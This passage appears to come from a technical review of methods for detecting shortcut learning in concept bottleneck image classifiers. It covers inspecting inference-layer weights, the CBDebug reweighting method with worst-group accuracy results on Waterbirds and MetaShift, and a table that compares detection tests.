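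Developers who train on task labels alone cannot use his remedy, because the penalty requires the true concepts. The penalty can even teach concepts by itself. An ordinary network trained with it, but without a concept loss, learned units that predicted the attributes with an AUC of 81%. An evaluator who checks only for a concept loss would miss this use of concept labels.

### Reading the inference layer

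If the inference layer computes weighted sums, an evaluator can list the concepts with the largest weights for each label and look for any that shouldn't matter. Enouen and Galhotra did this and found beach, harbour and lake among the top five concepts for "waterbird". They also tested what happens when users remove such concepts.

Six people reviewed two kinds of CBM, Post-hoc CBM and PIP-Net. Post-hoc CBM's concepts are words or phrases that CLIP compares with the image. PIP-Net's concepts are small image patches, and the reviewers saw the ten strongest examples of each. The reviewers marked concepts that seemed spurious, and the researchers deleted them.

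They then retrained the models with a method called CBDebug, which gives more weight to images that break the unwanted correlation. It first uses the model's own scores for the deleted concepts to estimate which images contain them. Next, it trains a classifier to distinguish the real combinations of these scores and labels from combinations with shuffled labels. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled set, the image's weight is

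u = η / (1 − η).

Suppose half the training birds are waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appear over water, and 95% of landbirds appear over land. Waterbirds over land make up 2.5% of the real data but 25% after shuffling, so each of those images gets a weight of 10. Waterbirds over water fall from 47.5% to 25%, so each of those images gets a weight of about 0.5. The method also mixes pictures of unwanted concepts, such as bamboo, into some of the low-weight images.

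The table gives worst-group accuracy. MetaShift is another set of photographs with misleading contexts.

| Model and data | Original | After deletion | After deletion and ordinary retraining | After CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
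| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |

Deleting concepts made Post-hoc CBM worse. The researchers suggest that because it had so few concepts, roughly 10 to 30, it had relied on the background and neglected the rest. Ordinary retraining restored reliance on the background through other concepts, with "sea" and "water" becoming top concepts for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

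After CBDebug, the top five concepts for both kinds of bird all described the birds. But Post-hoc CBM's accuracy on Waterbirds was only 52% in the worst group, compared with 74% on average. The model probably still relied partly on the background, either through concepts with smaller weights or through concepts with misleading names. For instance, CLIP's score for "hooked seabird beak" could partly depend on whether the image shows the sea. Worst-group accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting without the mixed images did slightly better, at 56%.

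A language model can take over the reviewing. On a dataset of celebrity faces, CBDebug with automated reviews raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 51%, while average accuracy fell from 76% to 69%.

Reading the weights works only if the concept names are right. For a model trained without concept labels, the evaluator has to match its concepts to names first, and a concept named "wing colour" that responds to the background will look harmless. A concept with a small weight can also have a large effect if its scores vary a lot, so multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its concept's scores makes the weights easier to compare.

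If the inference layer is too complex to read, the evaluator can shuffle its inputs. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez fed true concepts to their bird models' inference layers in the wrong order, and label accuracy fell from at least 98% to 0.5%. This rules out a layer that only counts how many concepts are present. Shuffling one concept at a time across images would show how much the layer depends on each, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the layer should depend on that concept. For example, a bird's habitat may be a legitimate clue for someone identifying birds in the wild but a spurious one for someone studying their anatomy.

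### Comparing the tests

| Test | Shortcut it can find | Needs true concepts? | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting solutions before training | Reasoning shortcuts that the labels allow | Only a list of the combinations in the data | Shortcuts that training never reaches |
| Concept accuracy and macro-F1 | Reasoning shortcuts | Yes | A wrong matching or annotation errors |
| Inference-layer F1 | A learned rule that is wrong for some combinations | Yes | Errors on combinations that the extractor never outputs |
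| Accuracy on images where a feature conflicts with the concept | A spurious feature in the extractor | Yes, and labels for the feature | Conflicting images that are harder for other reasons |
| Covering part of the image | An extractor that uses the wrong region | No, but it needs the concept's location | Scores that fall because the patch looks unnatural |
| Swap test | A private code between an extractor and its inference layer | No | Models that name the same states differently |
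| Ensemble disagreement | Reasoning shortcuts that differ between models | No | Unmatched names or unclear images |
| OIS and NIS | Scores that contain information about other concepts | Yes | Concepts that the model recognises poorly |
| CTL, ICL and conditional mutual information | Extra information about the label or other concepts | Yes | Annotation errors, or useful information missing from the concept list |
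| Reading the inference layer | Labels that depend on spurious concepts | Only to name unnamed concepts | A concept that looks irrelevant but is a legitimate clue |
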